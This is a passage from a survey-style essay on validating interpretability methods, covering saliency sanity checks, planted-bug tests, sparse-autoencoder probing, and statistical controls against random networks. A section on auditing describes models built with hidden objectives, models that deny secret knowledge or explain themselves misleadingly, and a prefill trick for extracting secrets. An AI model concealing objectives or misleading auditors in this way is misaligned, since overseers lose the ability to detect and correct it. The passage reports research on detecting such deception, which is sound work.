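Their other main example, carrying in addition, is harder to dismiss. To add 27 and 64, people carry a one from the units to the tens, and a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability had included the hypothesis that language models do the same. Rotations had not revealed a carry variable in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, although the model adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 percent accuracy. The slightly more flexible map revealed one that appeared to work. Swapping its value changed the answer by ten, as a change in the carry should.

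Sutter, Yao and colleagues checked this variable by moving activations to many points in the two-dimensional plane that the map had found and recording the model's answers. Sums with a carry were separated from sums without one along one diagonal, but the answer changed only along the other. In verb agreement, where the subject's grammatical number is a genuine variable, the inputs already lay in the regions that produce their own outputs. The researchers then removed the whole plane from the model's activations. Accuracy on addition fell only to 98.8 percent, compared with an average of 99.12 percent after removing random planes, so the model hardly needs the variable that seemed to control its answers. This evidence isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component, and the model may still represent the carry nonlinearly.

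Sutter, Yao and colleagues treat the illusion described by Makelov and colleagues as a special case. Their version avoids the main objection from Wu and colleagues because it doesn't treat a disconnected part as evidence of a fault. The mistake, in their version, is connecting the gender direction to the verb direction, even though the first may help the model choose between "he" and "she" and the second may be active in ordinary sentences.

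### Which part of the problem intervention removes

Guided backpropagation's main fault was that its maps barely depended on the layers that determine the class. Patching can't have this fault, because the effect of a patch must pass through all the later layers before anyone can measure it. Patching a whole component also leaves the researcher little to adjust. In GPT-2, this simple test did not support the direction that the search had found in the feed-forward block.

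The same problem arises when researchers train a direction or a map to produce the outputs their hypothesis predicts. The result then depends on the network, but many hypotheses can fit the same network, and some fit a random network just as well. Running the same search on a randomized copy shows how much of the score the search can produce by itself. This control works less well for parasite features, which can use directions the network learned in training. For those, a researcher has to check whether the network still performs the task without the variable, and whether ordinary inputs already differ along the direction that changes the output.

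## Tests with planted flaws and practical tasks

A comparison with a random network can show that an explanation depends on what a network has learned, but not that the explanation is useful. People use explanations to find faults in a model, to locate disease in an X-ray or to change what a language model writes. Researchers can test whether an explanation helps find faults by deliberately training a network with a fault, so they know what the explanation should reveal. They can test the other uses by comparing the explanation with the simplest alternative method for the same task.

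### Four planted bugs

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted four kinds of bug in image classifiers and examined the maps from 15 attribution methods.

| Planted bug | What the maps did |
|---|---|
| Every bird on a sky background, every dog in a bamboo forest | Marked the background |
| Wrong labels on 10 percent of the training images | Hardly changed for the mislabelled images |
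| Random weights in a trained network, from the top layer down | Hardly changed for guided backpropagation and similar methods until the lower layers |
| Test images of a kind the network never trained on | Looked much like maps from a suitable network |

The network trained on planted backgrounds sorted pictures of sky and bamboo without animals into the expected classes with 97 percent accuracy, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. Adebayo and colleagues scored each saliency map against two reference maps. The strict reference assigns all importance to the background, while the lenient one weights the background by the method's own map of the same scene without the animal. All 15 methods came close to the lenient reference, with a structural similarity (SSIM) between 0.78 and 0.98. Most scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against the strict reference, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad,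 the two winners of the ROAR test, scored below 0.08.

The lenient comparison is easy to pass, because a method that only outlined edges would mark the same bamboo stems with and without the dog, whatever the network had learned. Guided backpropagation scored 0.82, almost the same as the gradient at 0.83. Adebayo and colleagues checked that random noise scores about zero, but they did not report a score for a network trained on ordinary backgrounds. Their result shows that the maps mark the background, but not that they do so because of the planted bug.

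For every method, the maps for mislabelled images were similar to those from a network trained on the correct labels, with an SSIM of at least 0.73, so they gave little sign of the error. Influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a prediction, looked more promising. In an exploratory test with 50 mislabelled images, a reviewer following this ranking would have had to check an average of 11 percent of the training set to find each one.

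Results for images unlike the training data depended on the measure of similarity. The researchers made gradient maps for pictures of clothing, using one network trained on clothing and another trained on handwritten digits. The two sets of maps had an SSIM of 0.70 but a rank correlation of only about 0.001. A person looking at the maps would have had little reason to suspect that the second network had not been trained on clothing.

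### What the human testers relied on

In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells dog-breed classifiers. More than 80 percent had some experience with machine learning. They saw photographs, the predicted breeds and saliency maps, and rated whether the model was ready for sale on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The maps came from the gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients, which Adebayo and colleagues chose from the methods that had done better on randomization tests.

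Participants firmly rejected a network trained on random labels, giving it median ratings of 1, 2 and 1 for the three methods. They also rejected a network with a random top layer and one that had to classify unfamiliar breeds. In each case they mostly cited the predicted breeds, which were plainly wrong, and rarely cited the maps.

The planted backgrounds were harder to detect. The test photographs had the same backgrounds as the training photographs, so the predictions revealed little about the flaw, and participants had to rely on the maps. Most noticed that the maps did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, but participants were unsure what this meant. The median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, and some participants still recommended the model.

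Every participant saw maps, so the study can't show how people would have done without them. Adebayo and colleagues also caution that many people can recognize a mislabeled dog, and that testers might rely less on the predictions in an unfamiliar field.

### Faults that nobody suspects

A sky or bamboo background is easy to notice on a saliency map. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied a harder case, where an engineer receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's printed tag. They planted a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. Each signal appeared only in images of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag was only on images of children before puberty.

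To confirm that a network relied on signal $c$ for class $j$, they added the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched:

$$\text{spurious score} = \Pr\big[\text{prediction is } j \text{ with } c \;\big|\; \text{prediction is not } j \text{ without } c\big].$$

A network counted as spurious if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class. The table gives the SSIM for the tag in the hand X-rays. The ideal map marks only the tag.

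| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network, image with tag; ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network, image with tag; ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal networks, image without tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

Guided backpropagation, which had failed the 2018 test, came closest to the ideal map on the spurious network. It was also the most likely to raise a false alarm, because its maps marked the tag on the normal network too. The other methods had the same problem to a lesser degree. For the dog photographs, the gradient map was closer to the ideal on the normal network (0.76) than on the spurious one (0.71). An engineer who saw the tag highlighted therefore could not conclude that the network relied on it.

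An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one, where no map can reveal it. The blurred background was hard to detect with any of the attribution methods, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

TCAV, which tests how strongly a class score depends on a user-supplied concept, gave fewer false alarms. It found the tag and the stripes when they were among the supplied concepts, but it missed the blur. When the supplied concepts did not include the planted signal, its results for the spurious and normal networks were too similar to reveal the problem.

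The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model, using the same scale from 1 to 5, and warned some of them about possible spurious signals. Without a warning, the median rating of the spurious model was 3 with SmoothGrad, TCAV or influence functions and 4 with no explanation. With a warning, the median for TCAV fell to 2 and the others did not change.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when the signal is unknown. A rating of 3 is one point lower than without an explanation, but it is not a rejection. For influence functions, even this small benefit is doubtful because participants also rated the normal model 3, so the method may only have made them more cautious. Differences of one point may not mean much in any case, since participants who had a warning but no explanation rated the spurious model 4 and the normal one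 3. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a paper from the same year, has a more favourable subtitle, according to which some explanations "may be effective" for the task. The paper offers a score for comparing explanations of different types.

### Locating disease in chest X-rays

Medical researchers often use saliency maps to show where in a scan a disease is. Arun, Gaw and colleagues tested eight methods for this purpose in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020). They trained classifiers on 10,675 chest X-rays labelled for pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) and on 14,863 labelled for pneumonia. Both collections had outlines or boxes around the affected areas. They scored each map by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every pixel inside the marked area ranks above every pixel outside it.

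As a baseline, Arun and colleagues averaged all the marked areas from the training and validation images and used the result for every patient. It scored 0.142 for pneumothorax and 0.465 for pneumonia. Only XRAI, a method that builds on integrated gradients but scores whole regions, did significantly better, with 0.224 and 0.519. Networks trained to draw the outlines or boxes reached 0.404 and 0.596. These networks had the advantage of learning from marked areas, while the classifiers had seen only a yes or no for each image. But such a network is the better tool for locating a disease, and they recommend it for that purpose.

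These scores do not measure faithfulness, because a classifier may rely on something outside the marked area. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, which implies a pneumothorax.

They also ran a randomization test on the same classifiers, which allows a direct comparison between the two kinds of result.

| Method | Randomization test | Better than the average picture |
|---|---|---|
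| XRAI | failed on both datasets | yes |
| Integrated gradients | failed on both | no |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, smoothed integrated gradients | failed on pneumothorax, passed on pneumonia | no |
| Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | passed on both | no |

Guided backpropagation passes here because Arun and colleagues judged the maps after randomizing the whole network, which is known to distort them. They also used a separate threshold for each method. To pass, a method's maps from the trained and randomized networks had to be less alike than its maps of two different images. This standard is hard for the gradient to meet, probably because its noisy maps of different images already have little in common.

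### Why a method can pass and be useless, or fail and still help

A saliency method can pass a randomization test without producing useful maps, because the test measures only how much the maps change when the network is randomized. Guided backpropagation passed on the pneumonia images because its maps changed a great deal, but the trained network's maps were no better at locating the disease than the random network's. SmoothGrad also passed on these images, but the random network's maps were significantly better at locating the disease than the trained network's.

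By contrast, XRAI's maps stayed similar after randomization, perhaps because the regions it scores come from the image, but the trained network's maps were still significantly better at locating disease than the randomized network's. A small change in a map can make this difference if it occurs in the right place. Suppose an image has 100 pixels and the disease covers two of them. The trained network's map ranks these two first and second, while the randomized network's map swaps them with the pixels ranked third and fourth. The rank correlation between the maps is 0.9999, so the method clearly fails the randomization test. Yet a doctor who checks the two highest-ranked pixels finds the disease with the trained network's map and misses it with the randomized network's.

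Arun and colleagues also tested whether a method gives similar maps for two networks of the same design, trained separately on the same images. On the pneumothorax images, the SSIM was 0.643 for XRAI but only 0.176 for SmoothGrad. This requirement is in tension with the randomization test, which a method passes by responding to different weights. Two equally accurate networks may also rely on different evidence, in which case a faithful method should give different maps. In the 2022 study of unknown signals, SmoothGrad's maps for spurious and normal networks had an SSIM of 0.39 on images without the tag. The lower SSIM found by Arun and colleagues shows that separate training runs can produce differences at least that large with no planted fault.

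### Sparse-autoencoder probes against simple baselines

The same practical question applies to sparse autoencoders. If their latents match the concepts a language model uses, they should make some useful task easier. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this by probing on 113 datasets, ranging from recognizing front-page headlines to detecting ungrammatical sentences. An autoencoder computes its latents from the model's activations, so the latents can't contain more information than the activations do. A probe on the latents can outperform one on the activations only if the latents make the right pattern easier to learn, which should matter most when training data are scarce or flawed.

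For each dataset, the researchers took activations from the language model Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. They selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between positive and negative examples and trained a logistic regression on them. The competitors were five standard classifiers trained directly on the activations, including an ordinary logistic regression. To measure what the autoencoder added, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on validation data:

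$$\text{gain} = \text{AUC}(\text{best of baselines and SAE probes}) - \text{AUC}(\text{best of baselines}).$$

The AUC is the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The gain can be negative because the method that scores best on validation data may do worse on test data.

With up to 1,024 training examples per dataset, this practitioner would have chosen an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and done slightly worse on average as a result. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the task harder by using as few as two training examples, making one class rare or flipping up to half the labels. The autoencoders gave no meaningful advantage in any of these conditions. (For the flipped labels they compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, because the validation labels were unreliable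 too.)

The researchers had also expected latents to be more robust when the test data differed from the training data. One latent, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected that phrase in English with an AUC of 0.99. Its description suggested a general concept, but when they translated the texts into French, the AUC dropped to 0.64 because the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all. On eight datasets with changes of this kind, ordinary logistic regression generally did better than the autoencoder probe.

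Some of the autoencoders' apparent advantage disappeared when the researchers strengthened the baselines. An earlier study at Anthropic had found a small advantage for autoencoder probes that used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues adopted this approach, the share of datasets on which autoencoder probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent, but the baselines still used only the last token. With a baseline that also used the whole text, the share fell to 8.7 percent. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team describe this as a recurring pattern and add that they had wanted the autoencoders to win.

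Probing is only one use of sparse autoencoders, and Kantamneni and colleagues do not dismiss them as a whole. They concede that even a model's true concepts might give probes only a mild advantage. They found one case where a latent was clearly better, in a standard dataset where a quarter of the labels were wrong according to a majority vote of three language models. A single latent that responded to ungrammatical sentences was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, although researchers could use either method to help find the bad labels.

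### Detecting and steering concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with other methods at detecting whether a text contains a given concept and at steering, which means changing a model's activations so that its answers express the concept. The concepts came from a public list of latent descriptions, 500 for each of four layers in two Gemma models, and a language model wrote 144 training examples per concept.

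Most of the steering methods add a multiple of a vector $w$ to an activation $h$, giving $h + \alpha w$. For a sparse autoencoder, $w$ is the decoder direction of the latent whose description matches the concept. The simplest alternative, difference in means, subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. Another alternative is prompting the model to include the concept.

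A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and read fluently ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. The table gives averages over the four layers. Detection scores are AUCs.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
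| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (inexpensive fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (new in AxBench) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder, latent chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, latent chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

The lowest possible score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.165 means at least five in six answers got a zero on one or more of the three ratings. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering, so a direction that detects a concept well does not necessarily steer the model well.

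The autoencoder's poor detection score is partly due to its descriptions. When Wu and colleagues ignored the descriptions and used the labelled examples to choose a latent, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They acknowledge that automatic descriptions tend to focus on single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. But simple word counts scored almost the same, at 0.914, and choosing latents with examples did not improve steering.

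Autoencoders later did better at steering when Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used supervision to select and label the latents. Their autoencoders came close to LoRA on the same benchmark, so the latents evidently included better steering directions than Wu and colleagues had found. But LoRA had scored well below prompting, and using supervision gives up the autoencoder's advantage of learning without labels.

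### Google DeepMind changes its priorities

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team reported that they were giving lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, in which the team had invested heavily. Their main experiment tested probes meant to detect harmful requests, such as a user asking a chat model for help with a crime. The training set had 4,046 prompts. Another 3,850 prompts came from different sources and included jailbreaks (wording meant to get past a model's safeguards) that were not in the training set.

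A linear probe on the whole activation was almost perfect, even on the new prompts. The best single latent did worse. Probes that combined five or more latents were almost perfect on familiar data but less accurate on the new prompts, where the team had expected sparse probes to have the advantage. Training the autoencoders further on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. While examining their latents, the team noticed that one of those that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team removed such clues from the data, which probably helped the linear probe too, since it could otherwise have learned them.

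Besides this experiment, Smith and colleagues cited the negative results of Kantamneni and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues, and a failed attempt to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, as reasons for their decision. They argued that if autoencoders were a great advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat simple methods. They still expected autoencoders to be useful for investigating puzzling behaviour and did not advise everyone to stop working on them.

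Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected in the comments that the probing experiments did not test whether autoencoders break activations down into the right concepts. He argued that even a perfect set of latents might not produce probes that generalize better than ordinary ones. The team was also unsure whether an ideal autoencoder should have done better. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what to use for detecting harmful requests, but weaker evidence about whether the latents are real features of the model.

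Late in 2025, the team extended their change of approach to interpretability as a whole. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing problems that matter for safety, measuring progress on practical tasks, and designing new methods only after simple ones have failed. One commenter replied that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important scientific breakthroughs will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin.

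### Looking for hidden objectives

Researchers also use planted flaws to test tools for language models. In a 2025 auditing game, teams looked for a hidden objective that researchers had planted in a model. Sparse autoencoders at first seemed the best technique for this task, but Marks, who was involved in the game, later wrote that semantic search was also a good baseline. Semantic search finds passages by meaning instead of exact wording and needs no access to a model's activations. The autoencoders therefore added less than the original result had suggested. Marks concluded that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than he had realized.

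Later benchmarks compare such tools more systematically. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and gives a language model various tools to find these behaviours. Black-box tools, which only send prompts to the model being tested and read its answers, had the highest success rates. White-box tools, which examine the model's internals, helped with some models, especially those that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents. Those models were also the easiest to audit by other means.

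*Pando* (2026) points out another problem with such comparisons. If a model will reveal its hidden rule when asked in the right way, a white-box tool may seem to help only because the auditor using it asks better questions. *Pando* therefore gives every method the same record of questions and answers, and varies whether the model explains itself truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, no white-box method did better than prompting. Truthful explanations are also the easiest case for an auditor, since a model with a hidden objective may not describe it honestly.

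Some results favour white-box methods. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tests models that know something, such as the user's gender, but deny it when asked. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a verbalizer to answer questions about another model's activations. It reports that the verbalizer did better than earlier white-box methods on all three tasks of this kind, and matched or beat the best black-box method on two of them. In that black-box method, the researchers simply began a sentence in the user's turn with words like "The secret is" and let the model complete it.

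*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) is a more practical example. It tests for bias in a model's decisions by changing a concept inside the model instead of rewriting the input, as an ordinary black-box test does. In some cases it found substantial bias where the black-box test had found little. A second black-box test, which changed the inputs in a different way, confirmed that the bias was real.

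### Exploration as a use that benchmarks miss

Defenders of sparse autoencoders argue that most of the negative results come from the wrong kind of task. In AxBench and the probing studies, researchers start with a known concept and test whether a method can detect or control it. *Position* (2025) accepts that autoencoders may be worse at this, but argues that their strength is discovering concepts nobody has named. A researcher might use them to find an unexpected source of bias in a model, or a sign in medical data that predicts a patient's health. A labelled dataset can't test this directly, because someone has to choose the concept before writing the labels.

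The question marks that the DeepMind team found in their data are a small example. Nobody had been looking for them, and the team doubted that they would have noticed them with linear probes alone. Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar experience, but then found that a simpler method would have given them the same clue. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, a latent that responded to punctuation led them to notice that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. They then ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it responded most strongly to punctuation too.

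Marks sees more value in a different use, removing an unwanted concept without labelled examples of it. He and his colleagues studied a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies and relies partly on gender. They read the descriptions of its latents and switched off those related to gender, which reduced this reliance without any data labelled by gender. It later turned out that simply deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks says this makes him less confident that the method would work on harder problems, but he still thinks few other techniques could even attempt them. Another commenter doubted that such problems would arise in practice, since researchers could put the same effort into collecting the missing data.

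Discovery is harder to measure than detection, but researchers can measure it by planting flaws in a model. An auditor who doesn't know what was planted has to form a hypothesis, as the participants without a warning did in the 2022 study of spurious signals. Such a test can also include a group that has only simple tools, to show whether an autoencoder helps auditors form better hypotheses than those tools do.

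## How the lessons reached mechanistic interpretability

Doubts about saliency maps helped give mechanistic interpretability its name. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the term to Chris Olah, who introduced it in 2020 in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers about circuits in image classifiers. Olah explained the choice in two social media posts in 2024, which the paper quotes. In one, Olah says that many colleagues at Google Brain had been "deeply skeptical of things like saliency maps", and that Olah chose the term to set the work on circuits apart. In the other, Olah recalls a senior colleague who dismissed all interpretability as "bullshit" because saliency maps had been so disappointing. Olah wanted such people to reconsider the subject.

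Both quotations are recollections from several years later, and neither mentions "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps". Saphra and Wiegreffe list it among seven papers behind the growing scepticism, so it contributed to the doubts Olah was answering, but its share cannot be isolated. Olah responded by studying the algorithms in a network's weights instead, which left open how to check claims about those algorithms.

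The term's meaning has since widened. In its strict sense it requires a claim about causes inside the network, but researchers also use it for any study of a model's internals, for the work of a particular community, or for interpretability in general. It no longer even excludes gradients. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023, estimates the effect of an activation patch without running it. If $m$ is the output score, $h$ the original activation and $h'$ its replacement, the estimate is

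$$m(h') - m(h) \approx (h' - h) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial h}.$$

When $h'$ is zero, this is gradient times input with the sign reversed, applied to an activation instead of a pixel. It has the same weakness where the response has levelled off. But researchers can run the real patch on any component and compare the results, which users of a heat map cannot do.

### Two communities studying language models

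Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been studying the internals of language networks since about 2016, and in 2018 they held the first BlackBoxNLP workshop. They were already using probes, attention maps and interventions on single neurons. The circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, and a separate community formed around their work. Many of its members came from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning, and worried that advanced AI could threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, forums and chat servers. Some argued against publishing at all, because it might speed up the development of dangerous AI.

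Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the newcomers often reinvented existing methods and repeated old debates, such as how flexible a tool for reading activations should be. In 2023 the NLP researcher Jacob Andreas joked about "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Popular guides for new researchers began their reading lists on language models with work from 2021 or 2022, after the dispute over random baselines for probes. One guide, by Nanda, credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two other groups had used it in 2020.

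Much of this evidence could reflect either ignorance of earlier work or poor citation, because a resemblance between two methods doesn't show whether the later researchers knew of the earlier one. The mistaken credit for patching is stronger evidence of ignorance, because it shows that the method had spread among researchers who didn't know its origin.

The mechanistic side also has a good defence, part of which comes from Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves. They call the circuits approach crucial and new within computer vision, where most interpretability work had relied on saliency maps. In language models, the discovery of induction heads went beyond earlier descriptions of single attention heads by showing how heads work together to continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting "B" after "ABABA". Saphra and Wiegreffe add that mechanistic researchers have more often backed up their readings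 of attention patterns with causal tests. Nanda conceded at a 2023 panel that the mechanistic community's growing engagement with academic conferences had not extended to the specialist NLP venues. One obstacle was those venues' restriction on preprints, which the organizers have since lifted.

### A warning about single neurons

In October 2020, the year the name "mechanistic interpretability" appeared, Leavitt and Morcos's *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) extended the criticism of saliency maps to the study of single neurons. Leavitt and Morcos thanked Been Kim, a co-author of the 2018 paper, for feedback. They used that paper as a model of good practice and pointed out that its main conclusions needed only randomization and a rank correlation. They argued that saliency maps had confirmed what researchers hoped to find, whether or not it was true, and they saw the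 same danger in pictures of what a neuron responds to.

One example, from Ferenc Huszár, concerns a neuron that responds to random noise, like the static on an old television. A program that searches for the neuron's ideal input may return a plain grey square. If the noise is normally distributed, the grey average is the single most likely image, but almost no sample looks like it. When each of the 150,528 values in a small colour image varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, a typical noise image lies about 388 units from that average. The search can therefore correctly return an image that poorly describes what the neuron responds to.

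Leavitt and Morcos also show how to turn a vague claim into one that can fail. The claim "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" makes no specific prediction. A stronger hypothesis predicts that removing neurons selective for curves will reduce accuracy on round objects, and that the most selective neurons will matter most. It also includes an alternative, which is that the network relies on directions spread across many neurons. In that case, removing those directions should reduce accuracy more.

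Experiments of this kind had already produced surprising results. When Leavitt and Morcos trained image classifiers with a penalty on neurons that favour particular classes, the networks performed nearly as well without such neurons and sometimes better. Other researchers had removed a well-known "sentiment neuron" from a language network and found that it still detected sentiment almost as well.

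*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies this standard to later work and finds that causal and mechanistic papers state "weakly to moderately falsifiable" hypotheses more often than other interpretability papers do. But a properly testable claim about a fault in a model would also need a stable causal unit, predictable effects from intervening on it, and clear criteria for success or failure. Current causal methods often do not meet these conditions.

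### A sanity check for feature visualizations

The clearest case of direct transfer is *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023). Been Kim was a joint senior author, and the paper cites the 2018 test as the precedent for its own sanity check. It examines feature visualization, a method Olah helped develop. A program starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts it to make one unit of a network as active as possible. Researchers then read the result as a picture of what the unit detects.

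Geirhos and colleagues began by building networks in which the picture is false. They took a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to doughnuts, and trained a small classifier $E$ to give 1 for photographs and 0 for the artificial images that arise during visualization. With a large constant $k$, the wiring amounts to

$$B = \text{ReLU}(D - kE), \qquad C = \text{ReLU}\big(F - k(1 - E)\big), \qquad A = B + C.$$

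For a photograph, $E = 1$, so the large constant switches off $B$ and the new unit $A$ copies the feather unit. During visualization, $E = 0$, so $A$ copies the doughnut unit and the program draws a doughnut. A variant of this circuit could make units display the Mona Lisa. Replacing the visualizations of the whole last layer of Inception-V1 lowered its ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

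Such sabotage requires access to the network, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that it may rarely be plausible. It gave them the idea for a test of ordinary networks, which is whether a visualization and a photograph of the same class activate similar units on their way through the layers. They used the rank correlation between activations as the measure of similarity and rescaled it with two baselines:

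$$\text{score} = \frac{s_{\text{visualization}} - s_{\text{different}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{different}}}.$$

Here $s_{\text{same}}$ is the average similarity between photographs of the same class, $s_{\text{different}}$ is the average between photographs of different classes, and $s_{\text{visualization}}$ is the average between a class's photographs and its visualization. A good visualization should score close to 1. The scores were roughly 0 through the first two thirds of Inception-V1, so a cat visualization was no more similar to cat photographs than a photograph of an aeroplane was. The scores rose only in the last third.

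Unlike the 2018 test, this one does not randomize the network. Its baseline is a set of unrelated photographs. Even photographs of cats and aeroplanes share the ordinary properties of photographs, and a visualization lacks many of them, so it could contain real cat features and still score close to 0. Geirhos and colleagues accept differences in simple features such as edges, but argue that the middle layers, which respond to parts of objects, should respond similarly to a cat visualization and cat photographs.

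They also proved that visualizations alone can't guarantee an understanding of a unit, even if they find the exact images that make it most and least active. Consider two functions of one input between 0 and 1:

$$f(x) = x^{10}, \qquad g(x) = 1 - (1 - x)^{10}.$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ both have their minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and their maximum of 1 at $x = 1$, so they have the same visualizations. But at $x = 0.5$, $f$ is about 0.001 and $g$ is about 0.999. Someone who has only the visualizations can do little better than guess 0.5 for the output there. The theorem extends this to neural networks in general, but it covers the worst case and doesn't show how misleading a typical visualization is.

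Geirhos and colleagues repeat the 2018 caveat that passing a sanity check is necessary but not sufficient. They recommend using feature visualization to explore a network rather than to confirm a hypothesis, and combining it with real images that activate the unit, as Olah and colleagues had already done. Geirhos and colleagues thank both Olah and Ari Morcos in their acknowledgements, so the critics and the developers were in contact by then.

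Kim also worked on the impossibility theorem for attribution methods. Makelov and colleagues cited the saliency paper when they described their patching illusion, and the title "Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders" echoes the 2018 paper's title.

### A control whose result stayed in an appendix

The source of the shuffled transformer control in "Towards Monosemanticity" is harder to identify. Bricken and colleagues justify it as a way to separate the text's contribution from the model's. The saliency paper and earlier work on probes both use the same reasoning, and Bricken and colleagues do not present the control as an application of either. Olah, one of their co-authors, knew the complaints about saliency maps well, so some influence is plausible but not established.

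An appendix to "Towards Monosemanticity" reports that when a language model scored descriptions of the latents, the median score was higher for a transformer with shuffled weights than for the trained one. Bricken and colleagues found that this was because the shuffled network had more single-token latents, which are easy to describe. Among the remaining latents, the trained network's scored higher. Human raters also favoured the trained network, partly because they considered each latent's effect on the next word.

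The warning about automatic scores and its explanation were available in October 2023. The researchers had run the right control, but they reported its result far from their main claims. Heap and colleagues devoted a whole paper to a similar result in 2025.

### Casper's complaint about evidence and usefulness

Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT, made a broader criticism in the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, a series of blog posts that he discussed on the podcast AXRP (2023). He argued that mechanistic interpretability papers relied on hand-picked examples, studied toy tasks and needed too much expert labour. His main criticism was that they had not produced tools that engineers would choose for real problems.

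Casper's point about circuits comes closest to the 2018 lesson. He argued that finding a subnetwork that performs a task is weak evidence of a mechanism, because other researchers had made networks perform tasks just by deleting the parameters that didn't help. A search that keeps whatever supports a behaviour may therefore create the mechanism it appears to find. Casper still found several circuit studies convincing about the small networks they examined, and he wanted researchers to continue exploratory work while giving more effort to practical tests. One of his papers tested whether interpretability tools could find Trojans, hidden triggers that someone has planted in a network, much as Adebayo and colleagues had planted bugs in image classifiers.

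### Testing a finding against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the random-network control into a formal statistical test. Its comparison with brain imaging refers partly to what happened after the dead salmon study, when neuroscientists found that common analysis procedures produced too many false positives and that different teams could reach different results from the same scans. The paper argues that interpretability methods need similar scrutiny. It cites the 2018 saliency experiments as an example of the problem, but credits the idea for the solution to early work on probes and to a 2024 paper by Shi and colleagues that proposed hypothesis tests for circuits.

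The paper's equivalent of the dead salmon is BERT, a language model, with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then correlated the main directions of variation in every layer with whether the review was positive. Several correlations passed the usual threshold of $p < 0.05$, and a probe predicted sentiment with better than chance accuracy. The researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, and doing so would be expected to remove the significant ones. It is harder to deal with a score that is far above chance but no better than the score on a random network.

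For that case the paper proposes a test. Researchers choose a score $T$, such as a probe's accuracy, and compute it for the trained network. They then repeat the whole analysis on $B$ random networks of the same design and count how many do at least as well:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

The smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, where $B$ is the number of random networks. With 20 random networks the minimum is 0.048, so a finding passes the 0.05 threshold only if none of them matches the trained network. With 100 the minimum is 0.0099, and a finding can pass even if up to four match.

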